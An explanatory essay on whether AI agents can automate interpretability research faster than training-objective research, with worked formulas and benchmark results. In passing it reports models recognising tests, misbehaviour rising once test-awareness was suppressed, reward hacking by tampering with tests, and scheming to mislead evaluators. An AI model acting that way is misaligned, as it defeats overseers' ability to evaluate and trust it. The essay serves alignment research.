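# Can AI speed up interpretability research more than research on training objectives?

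## What are the two lines of research, and what would it mean to automate them?

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems behave as people intend, including in untested situations. Two lines of this research compete for people and money. *Interpretability research* explains a trained model's behaviour by examining its internal computations. *Training-objective research* studies what developers should train a model towards, how they can express that aim as rewards, data or written principles, and which training methods achieve it. AI systems now do a growing part of both kinds of work. A common claim is that they will speed up interpretability far more, because people can check interpretability results, while the results of a new training objective come slowly and are hard to verify.

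### From predicting text to behaving well

A language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple units joined by connections whose adjustable strengths are called weights. In *pre-training*, the network predicts what comes next in an enormous body of text, and after each error an algorithm shifts the weights slightly to make the right continuation more likely. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a government-backed survey of AI capabilities and risks, this stage covers billions or trillions of examples and occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The resulting base model can continue almost any document, but it does not reliably answer questions, refuse dangerous requests or indicate when it lacks an answer.

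*Post-training*, which comes after a model has learned to predict text, shapes how the model behaves. Developers can train the model to imitate examples of good answers. They can also use reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones. The reward for tone or helpfulness usually comes from human preferences, while the reward for mathematics or code can come from a program that verifies the answer. Some developers also write a set of principles describing the intended behaviour, which a model uses to write or grade training examples. Developers alternate between training and testing until the results look acceptable.

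Engineers don't write a model's behaviour line by line, so good test results don't establish what the model has actually learned. *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions*, from the AI company Anthropic, gives this as the reason to look inside a model, since its outputs may appear benign without it being clear whether the model produced them "for the right reason". Interpretability research starts from a trained or partly trained model, while training-objective research decides what goes into post-training. In practice, the two inform each other. In *Alignment is not solved*, Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, describes how the company's models had begun to notice when someone was testing them. His colleagues used methods that look inside the model to estimate how much this distorted the tests, and for Claude Opus 4.5 they traced much of the habit to one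 dataset and removed it.

### What interpretability produces

As a model processes a sentence, each layer computes a long list of numbers, which are the model's internal activity at that layer. A single number rarely corresponds to a concept a person would recognise, but a direction, meaning a particular weighted combination of the numbers, sometimes does. Such a direction is called a *feature*. To find many features at once, researchers train a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a second network that rewrites the internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. The features in the dictionary are unlabelled, so a person or another model has to look at the texts that activate each one and write a label for it, such as "legal disclaimers". A label like this is the smallest product of interpretability research, and anyone can test it by checking whether the feature responds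 to new legal disclaimers and to little else.

A *circuit* is a set of model components that together carry out one identifiable computation. Research on circuits produces both the set and an account of what each component contributes. Researchers often test such an account by *activation patching*, in which they replace a component's output with its output on another input to see what the component causes. Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". If a researcher swaps in one component's output from a sentence about the Colosseum and the answer changes to "Rome", that component evidently carries information about the landmark or the city.

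Building a detector takes less understanding than working out a circuit. The usual detector is a probe, a small predictor that learns to read a labelled property from the model's internal activity. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of practical interpretability methods, describes a linear version that multiplies the activity vector **z** by a learned matrix **W** and converts the result into probabilities, ŷ = softmax(**Wz**), while the language model stays frozen. Anthropic's example is a probe that signals whether a model is writing secure or insecure code. Anthropic also warns that a probe trained on artificial examples may fail on text the model generates itself. A probe can also score well by detecting something that merely accompanies the property.

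The most ambitious product is an audit report, which judges, with evidence, whether a model has some harmful tendency. Auditors sometimes use *steering*, which means adding or subtracting a feature's direction in the model's internal activity to change what it writes. *A pragmatic vision for interpretability*, published by Google DeepMind's interpretability team in December 2025, describes how Anthropic's alignment tests found no misbehaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5 until Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction for awareness of being tested. The rate of misbehaviour then rose to roughly 8%.

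Some of these are easier to check than others. A feature label makes one narrow prediction, but an audit report's verdict depends on what the auditors looked for, how they built the test situations and how they interpreted the results. A reader who wants to verify the verdict has to go through all of that again.

### The three jobs of training-objective research

Training-objective research is at least as mixed. One example is research on sycophancy, a model's habit of agreeing with a user's stated belief even when it is false.

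Someone has to choose what behavior to train for. It seems clear that a model should correct a user who has a date wrong, but much less clear what it should do when a user states a religious conviction or asks for reassurance about a decision they can no longer change. Experiments can show how people react to different answers, but they don't determine which answer a model should give.

To use the target in training, developers then have to express it as a reward, a dataset, or a written set of principles. A reward is nearly always a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for what one wants but can differ from it. Anthropic writes R* for the true reward, which nobody can compute, and R for the reward developers have, such as the approval of human raters. Random differences between R and R* may do little harm, but if the differences are systematic and the model is sophisticated enough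 to predict R − R*, training on R can teach it to exploit them. For example, raters who like agreement will reward sycophancy. *Reward hacking* is the general name for raising a score in ways that do not serve its purpose, as when a coding model tampers with the tests instead of fixing the program.

The remaining job is to find a training method that reaches a target somebody has already chosen and expressed. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave this job to AI agents. Humans picked ten failures, including sycophancy, and three to five benchmarks for each. The agents proposed training methods and improved them by *hill-climbing*, which means repeatedly changing a method and keeping the changes that raise its score. To check whether the gains generalised, the researchers used a *held-out test*, which they kept from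 the agents throughout. Chen and colleagues describe a division of labour in which a human chooses or builds the benchmarks, agents find promising methods and humans refine them.

Much of the disagreement about automating this line of research arises because people use "designing objectives" to mean different jobs, and they may not disagree about any fact. Some mean searching for a method, which agents already do, while others mean choosing the target and doubt that an agent can be left to do that.

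### Degrees of automation

"Automation" is an equally broad term. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, applies it to any use of AI that speeds up AI research, up to "full automation", where AI systems drive the entire process. The report covers research that makes AI more capable, but the same range exists in alignment research.

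At the modest end, an assistant speeds up a human who stays in charge. This has already happened. Leike writes that at the start of 2025 people at Anthropic wrote most research code by hand and that Claude now writes almost all of it. In an informal poll around the release of Opus 4.5 in November 2025, the company's alignment managers were willing to give up 10–25% of their headcount to keep their AI assistants and coding tools, which is a rough measure of what an assistant is worth.

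An *automated alignment researcher* (AAR) is an AI agent that proposes, runs and analyses alignment experiments by itself. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 each had a workspace, a forum for sharing findings and a server that scored every idea. Humans still chose the problem, and they deliberately chose one with a single objective measure of success. Anthropic says that most alignment problems are far less neat.

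In a field that needs no humans, agents would also have to choose the problems, invent the measures and judge what the accumulated results show together. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, sketches a late stage a little short of this, in which agents create new research paradigms and metrics while humans act much like a funding body that reviews the output of its grants.

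These degrees differ in how many stages of a project the AI takes on. A project consists of proposing something to try, running it, checking the result and deciding what to ask next. Running is the most automated stage, which fits what Toner and colleagues observe: AI systems help most with engineering, such as writing an experiment's code, fixing bugs and keeping a job from crashing. They count forming hypotheses, interpreting unexpected results and allocating computing power as the scientist's work. Proposing may turn out easier to automate than it looks. Anthropic suggests that agents with mediocre research taste (a sense of which ideas will pay off) can make up for it by trying very many ideas cheaply, in which case evaluating the results becomes the bottleneck.

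The argument about the two lines of research depends mainly on how well people can check the outputs. An output is *checkable* if people can test its correctness quickly, with few resources, and without relying on the judgement of whoever produced it. *Agent Systems for Academic Research Automation* proposes a similar principle, "verifier-matched autonomy", which holds that a system's apparent autonomy is meaningful only relative to how strong the available check on its claims is, how many resources it takes and how long it takes. *Hard-to-supervise tasks* have no clear test of success, and human judgement of them is systematically unreliable. Bowkis and colleagues distinguish these from tasks that are merely fuzzy, such as recognising a picture of a bus, which people do reliably even though nobody can write down the exact criteria. Their list of hard-to-supervise tasks includes deciding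 which research directions deserve resources, which is the last of the four stages, and working out what a measurable result implies about the alignment of a future, more capable model, which is a difficulty in both lines of research.

### The claim in its strongest form

Feature labels are easier to grade than theories of good behaviour, but this alone is weak support for the claim. The essay *Prospects for alignment automation* makes a stronger case by proposing a way to score new interpretability methods without anyone judging whether an explanation sounds right.

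The procedure uses two agents. A research agent develops an interpretability method, applies it once to a target model, and stores the findings. A second agent then attempts a series of tasks about the target model that the research agent has never seen, doing each task once with the stored findings and once without them. The method's score depends on how much accuracy the findings add and how much computation they save. A good task has an answer that takes a lot of computation to find by observing the model's behaviour, takes little to verify, and is in principle easier to find with knowledge of the model's internals. One example is predicting which of several training examples would most improve the model. Researchers can work out the true answer once by brute force, then use it to grade any number of methods. The essay estimates that about 25 such tasks would be enough.

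According to the essay, other alignment questions have no comparable metric. If the problem is to define precisely a concept such as corrigibility (a system's readiness to accept correction and shutdown) or power-seeking, then by definition no metric is known at the outset. The essay therefore claims that AI agents will speed up interpretability long before objective design, because a machine can check the products of interpretability research but not those of objective design.

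The essay rules out tasks that rely on another model as judge, because a long enough search would learn the judge's biases. This excludes some of the safety questions researchers would most like to ask. The essay also says that simple automation of this kind may help only with safety problems whose objectives are well specified.

I think the bigger weakness is that the comparison is between the most measurable part of interpretability and the least measurable part of training-objective research, which is choosing and defining the target.

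Researchers looking for a training method for a fixed target can often score their results, and Leike lists several other areas of alignment where researchers have found ways to measure progress. For example, automated audits track how well production models behave, and automated attacks test their safeguards.

Evidence for the claim would have to show three things together. First, agents can produce labels, circuits and detectors that pass tests no expert has to interpret, and that keep passing once agents start optimising for those tests. Second, these outputs help answer a safety question, rather than only adding correct facts about a model. Third, agents working on training objectives stall, or raise benchmark scores without improving the model's behaviour outside the benchmark.

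The claim would be weaker if agents made large gains in training that held up in held-out tests, or if they produced interpretability results faster than people could come to trust them. There are early signs of the second. A speaker in *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, said that by 2025 the bottleneck had moved from getting agents to run experiments to reviewing and trusting their results.

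A third possibility is that both fields contain some work that is easy to automate and some that is hard. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith is most optimistic about automating work that people can evaluate through empirical feedback or formal methods, which he distinguishes from what he calls conceptual alignment research. Under that division, searching for better training data and labelling features could both fall in the first group, while reaching an audit's final verdict and choosing what a model should value could both fall in the second.

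## Why would checkable results make research easier to automate?

Carlsmith gives two reasons why automation depends on evaluation. If people can tell good work from bad, they can train an AI system directly on that judgement. Even without such training, they can try a setup, check the output and adjust the setup until the results are good. When people can't evaluate the work well, the system may learn to exploit their biases or cheat on the evaluation, or it may produce work that nobody knows how to interpret.

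Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. In "number go up" research, they check whether a precise metric improved. In what he calls normal science, they ask fuzzier questions, such as whether an experiment was well designed and whether a hypothesis fits the data. People have a good record of settling those questions because they can correct their mistakes with experiments and formal methods such as proof. In conceptual research, they can only think and argue, and their record in philosophy, futurism and politics is much weaker. These categories don't depend on how much insight the work took. Relativity was a huge conceptual breakthrough, but Carlsmith doesn't count it as conceptual research because other physicists could test its predictions and check its mathematics.

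Carlsmith's examples of empirical alignment research come from both interpretability and research on training objectives. They include tracing a model's circuits and confirming the account by intervening on features, and testing whether a change in training reduces reward hacking. Most of his examples of alignment work that tries to improve a metric are about training, such as lowering a model's rate of sycophancy. His examples of conceptual research include formal definitions of agency and overall strategies for building AI safely.

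### Evaluating an output and evaluating the process behind it

A reader can judge a string theory textbook's accuracy by trying to follow the physics, which Carlsmith calls output-focused evaluation, or by looking into the authors' reputations and the peer review, which is process-focused evaluation. Most real judgements mix the two. A detective believes a detailed, consistent alibi partly because an ordinary suspect probably couldn't invent one. A superintelligence could, so the same alibi from it would be weak evidence. A manager's code review may catch accidental bugs but miss bugs that an employee hid on purpose. The review is still good enough if the manager has other reasons to trust the employee.

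People usually have good reason to think that a human colleague is trying to do good research, but much weaker reason to think so about an AI agent, so they have to rely more on examining the agent's output. Checkability therefore matters more for automated research than for human research, because people can accept a checkable result while knowing very little about how it was produced.

For work that people can't grade, Carlsmith suggests running experiments to gather process evidence. Suppose evaluators can grade physics problems of difficulty one and two but not three. They can train a model on the easiest problems, see whether its skill carries over to difficulty two, and treat the result as evidence about difficulty three. Interpretability could also help, because a tool that revealed what a model was trying to do would give people a reason to trust work they couldn't grade. These methods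 fail if the model is scheming, meaning that it deliberately behaves well in tests to mislead the people running them.

Carlsmith therefore proposes automating empirical alignment research first, then using a great deal of that automated research to find out which evaluation methods work, including methods for conceptual research. For example, researchers could hold recent string theory results out of a model's training data and see whether physicists from other specialities can reproduce them with the model's help. They could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and measure whether AI assistance helps readers find them.

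The argument is weakest where it moves from questions with known answers to questions without any. Carlsmith himself doubts that a giant team of untrained people could evaluate new string theory, however finely someone divided the task, and human experts may one day have the same trouble evaluating AI research.

### How much faster a project gets

Suppose AI makes a fraction *f* of a project's work *s* times faster and leaves the rest alone. A project that used to take one unit of time now takes (1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*, so

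speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*).

This is Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to calculate how much faster a program runs on many processors. In two invented examples, AI does its share of a project 10 times faster (*s* = 10). If AI can do 80% of the work, the new time is 0.2 + 0.08 = 0.28 of the original, and the project goes about 3.6 times faster. If AI can do 40%, the new time is 0.6 + 0.04 = 0.64, and the project goes only about 1.6 times faster. Infinitely fast agents would raise these speedups to 5 and about 1.7, so beyond a certain point the share of work that AI can do matters far more than its speed.

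Checkable results increase the share of a project that AI can speed up. Without a quick test, a person has to read every output, and that part of the project stays slow. Errors also compound. If each step of a hundred-step task succeeds 99% of the time, the whole task succeeds only 37% of the time. An automatic test between steps lets an agent find and repair a failure without waiting for a person. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) uses the same hundred-step example in a model of people working with AI agents. The model divides human effort into specifying the task, splitting it up, verifying the output and correcting it. Automatic tests reduce the verifying and correcting, but someone still has to specify what they want, because knowing that an answer is wrong doesn't tell you what the right one is. This limits how much tests can help training-objective research, where choosing the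 target is one of the main jobs.

Amdahl's law doesn't account for people changing what they do when part of their work gets faster. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, examined Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If researchers used to spend half their time on code, and always needed code and other work in the same proportions, their code output could at most have doubled. They must have moved towards work that uses more code. Under a standard economic model that allows for this shift, research output per person rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8, whereas Amdahl's law with *f* = 0.5 and *s* = 8 gives 1.8.

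Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, because AI probably speeds up low-stakes code more than high-stakes code. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions. If AI-written code is nearly twice as long for the same functionality, the estimate falls to around 2. He also worries about barely useful code that people would never have written by hand. A research field could similarly shift towards whatever agents can produce and check easily.

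### How many of the accepted results are right

Going faster only helps if the results are right. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that agents produce 1,000 findings and 200 of them are right. A check passes 90% of the right ones, which is 180. If it also passes 5% of the 800 wrong ones, that adds 40 false findings, and 82% of the accepted results are right (180 of 220). If it passes 40% of the wrong ones, that adds 320, and only 36% are right (180 of 500). In general, if a share *p* of outputs is right, and the check passes a share *t* of right outputs and *w* of wrong ones, then

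share of accepted results that are right = *pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*w*).

Both versions of the check let through the same true findings, so a researcher who counted only those findings would see no difference between the two.

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) shows that this share, called the check's precision, also limits how much people gain by letting a model retry until the check accepts an answer. The study covered 37 models on nine benchmarks, with models both solving problems and judging solutions. Judging helped least when a model judged its own answers and most when the judge came from a different model family. Better problem solvers were also more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or closely related models. These results support requiring checks that don't depend on the judgement of whoever produced the result.

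Making more attempts doesn't compensate for a lax check. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives the chance of ending up with a correct answer when a system makes *N* independent attempts at a task and picks at random among those the check accepts. If *a* is the chance that an attempt is both right and accepted, and *A* is the chance that it is accepted at all, the chance of a correct answer is (*a*/*A*)(1 − (1 − *A*)^*N*). With the invented numbers above, the strict check gives 75% after ten attempts and levels off at 82%, while the lax check has already levelled off at 36% after ten. Adding judges may not help much either, because they tend to make the same mistakes. In one set of mathematics problems that Iyengar examined, a third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of eight AI judges.

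The result also depends on how often the agents' findings are right before any check. If only 2% are right instead of 20%, just 27% of the findings that pass even the strict check are correct. *NOVA* (2026), a theoretical paper on the limits of discovery by AI, describes how this could get worse over time. As valid new results become rarer and the rate of false acceptances stays constant, invalid results come to dominate the accepted ones, and a system that learns from its accepted results then produces more like them. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), on training models to do mathematics, similarly derives that the more attempts a problem needs before one passes the check, the more likely that pass is to be false. So a finding that an agent reached on its thousandth try needs a stricter check than one it reached on its third.

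### Five components of checkability

So far "checkable" has stood for one quantity, but it has at least five components:

- **Cost:** how much money, computing power and expert time one test takes.
- **Delay:** how long people wait for the answer.
- **Ground truth:** whether there is a known right answer to compare with.
- **Resistance to gaming:** whether the test still works once agents are trying to pass it.
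- **Closeness:** how much passing the test tells people about what they actually care about.

This list overlaps with a well-known one from AI training. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, proposes that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He looks for tasks where everyone agrees on what a good solution is, where people can test a solution within seconds and test many at once, and where the test tracks quality closely. Solutions should also be easy to rank by quality, which lets an agent follow small improvements. His list has no separate entry for gaming, but a score that tracks quality closely among ordinary outputs can stop doing so among the outputs that agents find by pushing the score up. This problem is more pressing when a test takes few resources, because agents can make more attempts at it.

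Empirical alignment research compares well with most sciences on cost and speed. Carlsmith notes that researchers can examine and change a model's internals and run experiments at computer speed, often with modest computing power. This advantage shrinks when an experiment requires repeating pre-training. Within alignment, testing a feature label on new texts takes far less computing power than training a model by a new method and testing its behavior.

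People can make some results easier to check by preparing the ground truth in advance. Wei's examples are an answer key for a competition problem and a good set of test cases for a program, which take work to create once and then make every later check easy. *Prospects for alignment automation* similarly proposes computing the answers to interpretability tasks once, by brute force. Researchers can also build a benchmark for sycophancy and reuse it to grade any number of training methods. But preparation alone can't produce an answer key for what a model should say to a grieving user, because people would first have to agree on the answer.

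Both lines of research struggle to measure something close to what matters, which is whether a model is safe. Bowkis and colleagues point out that nobody can measure the alignment of a sufficiently advanced AI directly, because that would mean putting it where it could do serious harm and observing what it does. Researchers instead use proxies, such as honesty tests and probes, and then judge how much they can infer from them. Bowkis and colleagues think automated research could get this judgment wrong while still seeming convincing. For example, a feature label can be cheap and quick to test, and also correct, yet irrelevant to whether the model is safe.

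### Two attempts to score the fields

*Which technical AI safety fields are going to be automated first?*, a 2026 forum post by someone moving into the field, ranks ten areas by the quality of their feedback and by how much AI companies would gain from automating them. Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer a model's computations, scores 5 out of 5 for feedback because researchers can test methods such as steering by reading what the model then writes. Theoretical alignment, which includes work on which values an AI should have, scores 1. Interpretability ranks second overall, behind research on using AI to help people supervise AI, which scores 3 for feedback but 5 for companies' incentive to automate it. The author calls the ranking "pretty rough and hand-wavy" and expects new interpretability methods to need some human insight.

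The ranking has no entry for research on training methods. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?*, a forum post from January 2026, includes one, though it counts post-training methods as research on making AI more capable. Its author scored ten areas on seven factors, averaging personal judgements with ratings from Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT. A higher score means an area is easier to speed up, and each area's overall score is a weighted average of the seven factors.

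| Area | Feedback quality (of 10) | Freedom from computing bottlenecks (of 10) | Overall (of 10) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Interpretability | 3.88 | 7.88 | 5.53 |
| Post-training methods | 7.38 | 4.38 | 6.21 |
| Alignment theory | 1.38 | 10.00 | 4.04 |

The two posts agree about theory but disagree sharply about interpretability, probably in part because each author had different work in mind. The 2026 ranking gives interpretability its top mark based on methods with an immediate visible effect, such as steering, while the January scores draw on a sample of papers from across the field. In the January scores, interpretability ranks behind post-training overall, leading only on lower computing needs and shorter tasks, and its feedback is much worse. Neither author measured anything, and according to the January post, its conclusions are sensitive to the weights, so the scores are best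 read as informed guesses.

Commenters on the 2026 ranking objected that models already have enough technical knowledge but lack a general ability to do open-ended research, so all the fields will be automated at about the same time once models gain that ability. The author replied that models will learn some skills, such as implementation and review, before others, and that the fields that rely most on those skills will be automated first. But the author agreed that the other fields wouldn't be far behind. If so, the order matters only until the other fields catch up, and a short gap would be a poor reason to move people from one line of research to the other.

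The other objection was that the parts of alignment that are hardest to automate are also the most important, with the possible exception of reverse-engineering a model completely. If that is right, a project that goes 3.6 times faster may still spend most of its time on the part that decides whether it succeeds. Carlsmith's sequence offers a partial answer, which is to use the work that is easier to automate to help people judge the work that is harder to automate. He is cautiously optimistic that people can build an AI that does alignment research as well as top human experts without major conceptual advances that no experiment can test. He expects that building a safe superintelligence will require such advances.

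## How well can AI agents find and label the features inside a model?

If checkable results make research easier to automate, agents should do especially well at finding and labelling features, because a computer can test a label within seconds. In the 2026 experiments, agents came close to a human reference at finding features that respond to a given concept, but did much worse at finding features that make the model produce the concept.

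### How a sparse autoencoder works

For each token (a word or piece of a word), an SAE's encoder turns a layer's list of numbers, **h**, into a much longer list, **z**, which has one number per feature and is almost entirely zeros. Its decoder then tries to rebuild **h** from **z**:

**z** = Encoder(**h**)

**ĥ** = **b** + *z*₁**d**₁ + *z*₂**d**₂ + … + *z*ₘ**d**ₘ

Here *m* is the number of features, *z*₁ is how strongly feature 1 is active, **d**₁ is that feature's direction and **b** is a fixed offset. Training pushes **ĥ** to match **h** while keeping the number of active features small. If only features 12 and 907 are active on a token, at strengths 30 and 5, then **ĥ** = **b** + 30**d**₁₂ + 5**d**₉₀₇, and a researcher has two features to interpret instead of thousands of numbers.

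This training doesn't require a feature to match a concept that people recognise. Researchers can test a feature by looking at what activates it, or by steering the model with it to see what it causes. Steering replaces **h** with **h** + *α***d**, where *α* sets the strength. A feature can pass one test and fail the other. For example, it may activate on every Portuguese sentence, even though steering with it does nothing to make the model write Portuguese.

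### From a single label to a loop of experiments

To label a feature automatically, a program runs the model on a large collection of texts and keeps the ones that activate the feature most. A language model reads them and writes a label. A judge model then gets the label and a shuffled set of new texts and predicts which of them activate the feature. The usual score combines precision (the share of the texts it picked that really activate the feature) and recall (the share of activating texts that it picked):

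F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The method comes from OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), in which GPT-4 wrote and scored explanations of individual neurons. According to Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability*, the researchers ran 50,000 texts through the model being studied, gave GPT-4 the 20 that activated each neuron most, and confirmed that people preferred the explanations that scored well. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to SAE features and added five scoring methods that need less computation.

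The ground truth in this test is the measured activations, which don't depend on anyone's opinion. But the score depends heavily on the comparison texts. Most features fire rarely, so few texts in a random sample activate them, and a vague label is enough to tell those few from the rest. The label "French" would score well against random English text even if the feature fired only on informal French.

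A label written in one attempt often has this fault. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) introduces InterpAgent, a system that tests and revises its labels. The agent writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature if the label is right, and 12 similar prompts that shouldn't. It runs them through the model, scores the label on seven metrics, and proposes a revision based on where the label did worst. This usually takes four or five rounds. Four metrics rely on a language model's judgement, and one compares the label's wording with the texts. The other two, a significance test and Cohen's *d*, use only measured activations. Cohen's *d* is the difference between the two groups' average activations divided by their pooled standard deviation. If labels with quite different meanings score equally well, the agent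 reports that the feature has several meanings.

One feature had the automatic label "expressions related to knowledge and understanding, particularly about technology and troubleshooting". After testing, the agent's best label described informal French in discussions of technology. The original label didn't mention French. Cohen's *d* rose from 0 to 2.53, but F1 rose only from 0.89 to 1.00, a difference of one text in a test of ten.

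The agent can also test a label causally by steering the model with the feature. When it added a feature it had labelled as Spanish language and culture, the model changed its holiday recommendation from Italy to "España". This check is optional, and by default it doesn't affect which label ranks best.

### Did the loop improve the labels?

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando compared each original label with up to four revisions. A revision ranked best for 63.5% of 1,600 features with GPT-4o mini as the agent's model, 79.2% of 300 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 83.3% of 60 with Claude 4 Sonnet. They conclude that refinement consistently beats one-shot labelling.

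These numbers are weaker evidence than they look, because each original label is compared with four revisions. If all five labels were equally good, a revision would rank best 80% of the time by chance. Gemini and Claude are at about that level. GPT-4o mini is well below it, and its original label ranks best more often than any single revision. A fairer test would compare the original with only the final revision, on texts the agent hadn't used.

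The scores are also noisy. Two of the revised labels for the French feature differ only in a few words, and both describe informal French syntax and colloquial language in discussions of technology. One got a Cohen's *d* of 1.39. The other got −0.72, which means that the prompts meant to activate the feature activated it less than the controls did. The agent writes new test prompts for each label, so a difference this large between near-synonyms probably comes from the prompts. More prompts per label would help and would cost little. With GPT-4o mini, the full loop took about three minutes and $0.006 per feature, compared with seven seconds and $0.0002 for a single label. Running the full loop on a dictionary of 131,072 features would cost about $800.

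The evidence that InterpAgent can find features is better. In this mode, the user names a topic, and the agent looks for features that fire more on prompts about that topic than on other prompts. Researchers at OpenAI had earlier spent about a day identifying by hand four neurons that a small code-writing model used to close quotation marks. InterpAgent found two of them in under two minutes. It had little chance of finding the other two. One fires on both kinds of quotation mark, while the agent was looking for differences between them, and the other works on a signal that the agent wasn't measuring.

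Searching for features in an ordinary model produced far more false leads. For five language families, the statistical search returned 8,353 candidates, and an AI judge kept 69. Those 69 features fired more on the right languages than on random controls. Nobody reports how many good features the judge rejected.

### Twenty searches with a known reference

In *SAEScientist-Bench* (September 2026), Tan, He and colleagues gave ten agents the same 20 search tasks and graded the results against features that human experts had picked. In each task, the agent has to find the one feature that best represents a concept among the 131,072 in an SAE trained on a layer of Gemma-2-9B-IT, an open model from Google. The tasks cover 17 concepts, including Portuguese, Latin, cats, tax filing, clinical symptoms and weather forecasts, and three of the concepts appear at two different layers.

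The agent writes its own test texts, up to 64 at a time. A tool returns either the features that the texts activate most or the measurements for features the agent chooses to compare. The agent has an hour and no internet access, and it submits one feature. Each agent did every task three times, for a total of 600 investigations.

The grading produces three scores from texts that the agents never see: eight that express the concept, eight that could be confused with those (such as English sentences about Portuguese) and four unrelated ones.

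Rank measures how prominent the feature is. On each text that expresses the concept, the grader sorts all 131,072 features by activation and notes the position of the submitted one. If *r* is its average position and *r*ₑ is the average position of the expert's feature, then

rank score = 100 × 2*r*ₑ / (*r* + *r*ₑ).

A score of 100 means that the agent has equalled the expert, and the maximum is 200.

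Selectivity measures whether the feature tells the concept apart from the other texts. AUROC is the probability that a random text expressing the concept activates the feature more than a random control text does, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5, so the score rescales it:

selectivity = 100 × max(0, 2 × AUROC − 1).

For steering, Gemma answers 20 ordinary requests with the feature's direction added, with a random direction of the same length added, and with nothing added. GPT-4o, acting as a judge that doesn't know which answer is which, rates from 0 to 4 how strongly each one expresses the concept. If *T* is the average rating with the feature and *T*₀ is the higher of the two control averages, then

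steering = 100 × max(0, (*T* − *T*₀) / 4).

The overall score is the plain average of the three. The table shows the expert reference and six of the ten agents.

| | Rank | Selectivity | Steering | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expert reference | 100.0 | 98.9 | 57.8 | 85.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 74.3 | 92.9 | 30.3 | 65.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.4 | 91.9 | 29.0 | 65.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 73.5 | 92.0 | 29.7 | 65.0 |
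| Grok 4.6 | 67.2 | 90.1 | 31.5 | 62.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51.7 | 90.0 | 30.2 | 57.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 46.9 | 83.4 | 20.5 | 50.3 |

Even the weakest agent scored 83 for selectivity, and the best came within six points of the expert. No agent got much more than half the expert's steering score. Selectivity accounts for only 2 points of the 19.7-point overall gap between Kimi K3 and the expert, while rank and steering account for about 9 each.

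### One search from start to finish

In one of its Portuguese investigations, GPT-5.6 Sol began with eight Portuguese passages on different topics and retrieved the 80 features that each activated most. The feature it eventually chose wasn't in any of the eight lists. Sol then widened the search to the top 500 and, according to its own report, found a feature that appeared in the lists for nine of twelve Portuguese texts.

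Sol then compared candidates on texts designed to separate them. One candidate fired at 33.8 on a Portuguese passage about Sunday mornings but at zero on a request for a restaurant table, so it couldn't be a general feature for Portuguese. The feature Sol eventually chose fired on both, at 7.0 and 6.6. It stayed at zero on a Spanish translation and on an English description of the Portuguese language, but responded a little to Galician, a close relative of Portuguese (4.2), and to a bare list of Portuguese words (5.0). Finally, Sol extended a one-word thank-you into a full sentence, which raised the activation from 1.0 to 8.5, and then submitted the feature.

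On the hidden texts, every Portuguese sentence activated Sol's feature more than any control did, so the AUROC was 1 and the selectivity score was 100. In steering, the average rating was 3.55 out of 4 and the controls got zero, so the score was 100 × 3.55/4 = 88.75, slightly above the expert's 85. But the feature's activations were weak compared with those of other features. Its average position was 642.6, against 13 for the expert's feature, so its rank score was 100 × 2 × 13 / (642.6 + 13) = 3.97. The average of the three scores was (3.97 + 100 + 88.75)/3 = 64.2 for Sol and 95 for the expert.

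Whether Sol should have lost 31 points here is debatable, because its feature separated the texts as well as the expert's did and steered slightly better. The feature's prominence in the dictionary matters little to someone who wants to detect Portuguese or make the model write it.

Other agents got very different results with the same tool. Kimi K3 found the expert's feature in four rounds of tests. Claude Opus 5 wrote a sensible set of matched texts, but its candidate feature fired more strongly on the English translation (4.5) than on the Portuguese text (3.8). It submitted that feature anyway and scored 13.9. In this set of ten investigations, seven agents submitted features with a steering score of zero.

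### Why steering lags

Agents often came across the right feature but didn't submit it. Opus 5 submitted the expert's feature in 25 of its 60 investigations, and in another 27 it measured that feature directly but submitted a different one. Sonnet 5 submitted the expert's feature about as often, but in 21 investigations it saw the feature in a list of results and never tested it. Searching more didn't reliably help. Sol wrote about 115 texts per task, while Kimi wrote 39.

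Agents designed good experiments more reliably than they interpreted the results. On the cat task, Opus 5 suspected that a strong candidate was responding to the letters "cat" and not to the animal. It tested "Copycat killer" and "Catalytic converter", which activated the candidate at 44.0 and 24.5, so it rejected the candidate. On the clinical symptoms task, GLM-5.2 ran an equally good test, using a patient history with no symptoms. Its candidate activated at 70.3, but GLM-5.2 dismissed this as negligible and submitted the candidate anyway. An automatic test removes the need for an expert to judge the final result, but the agent still has to judge its own results along the way.

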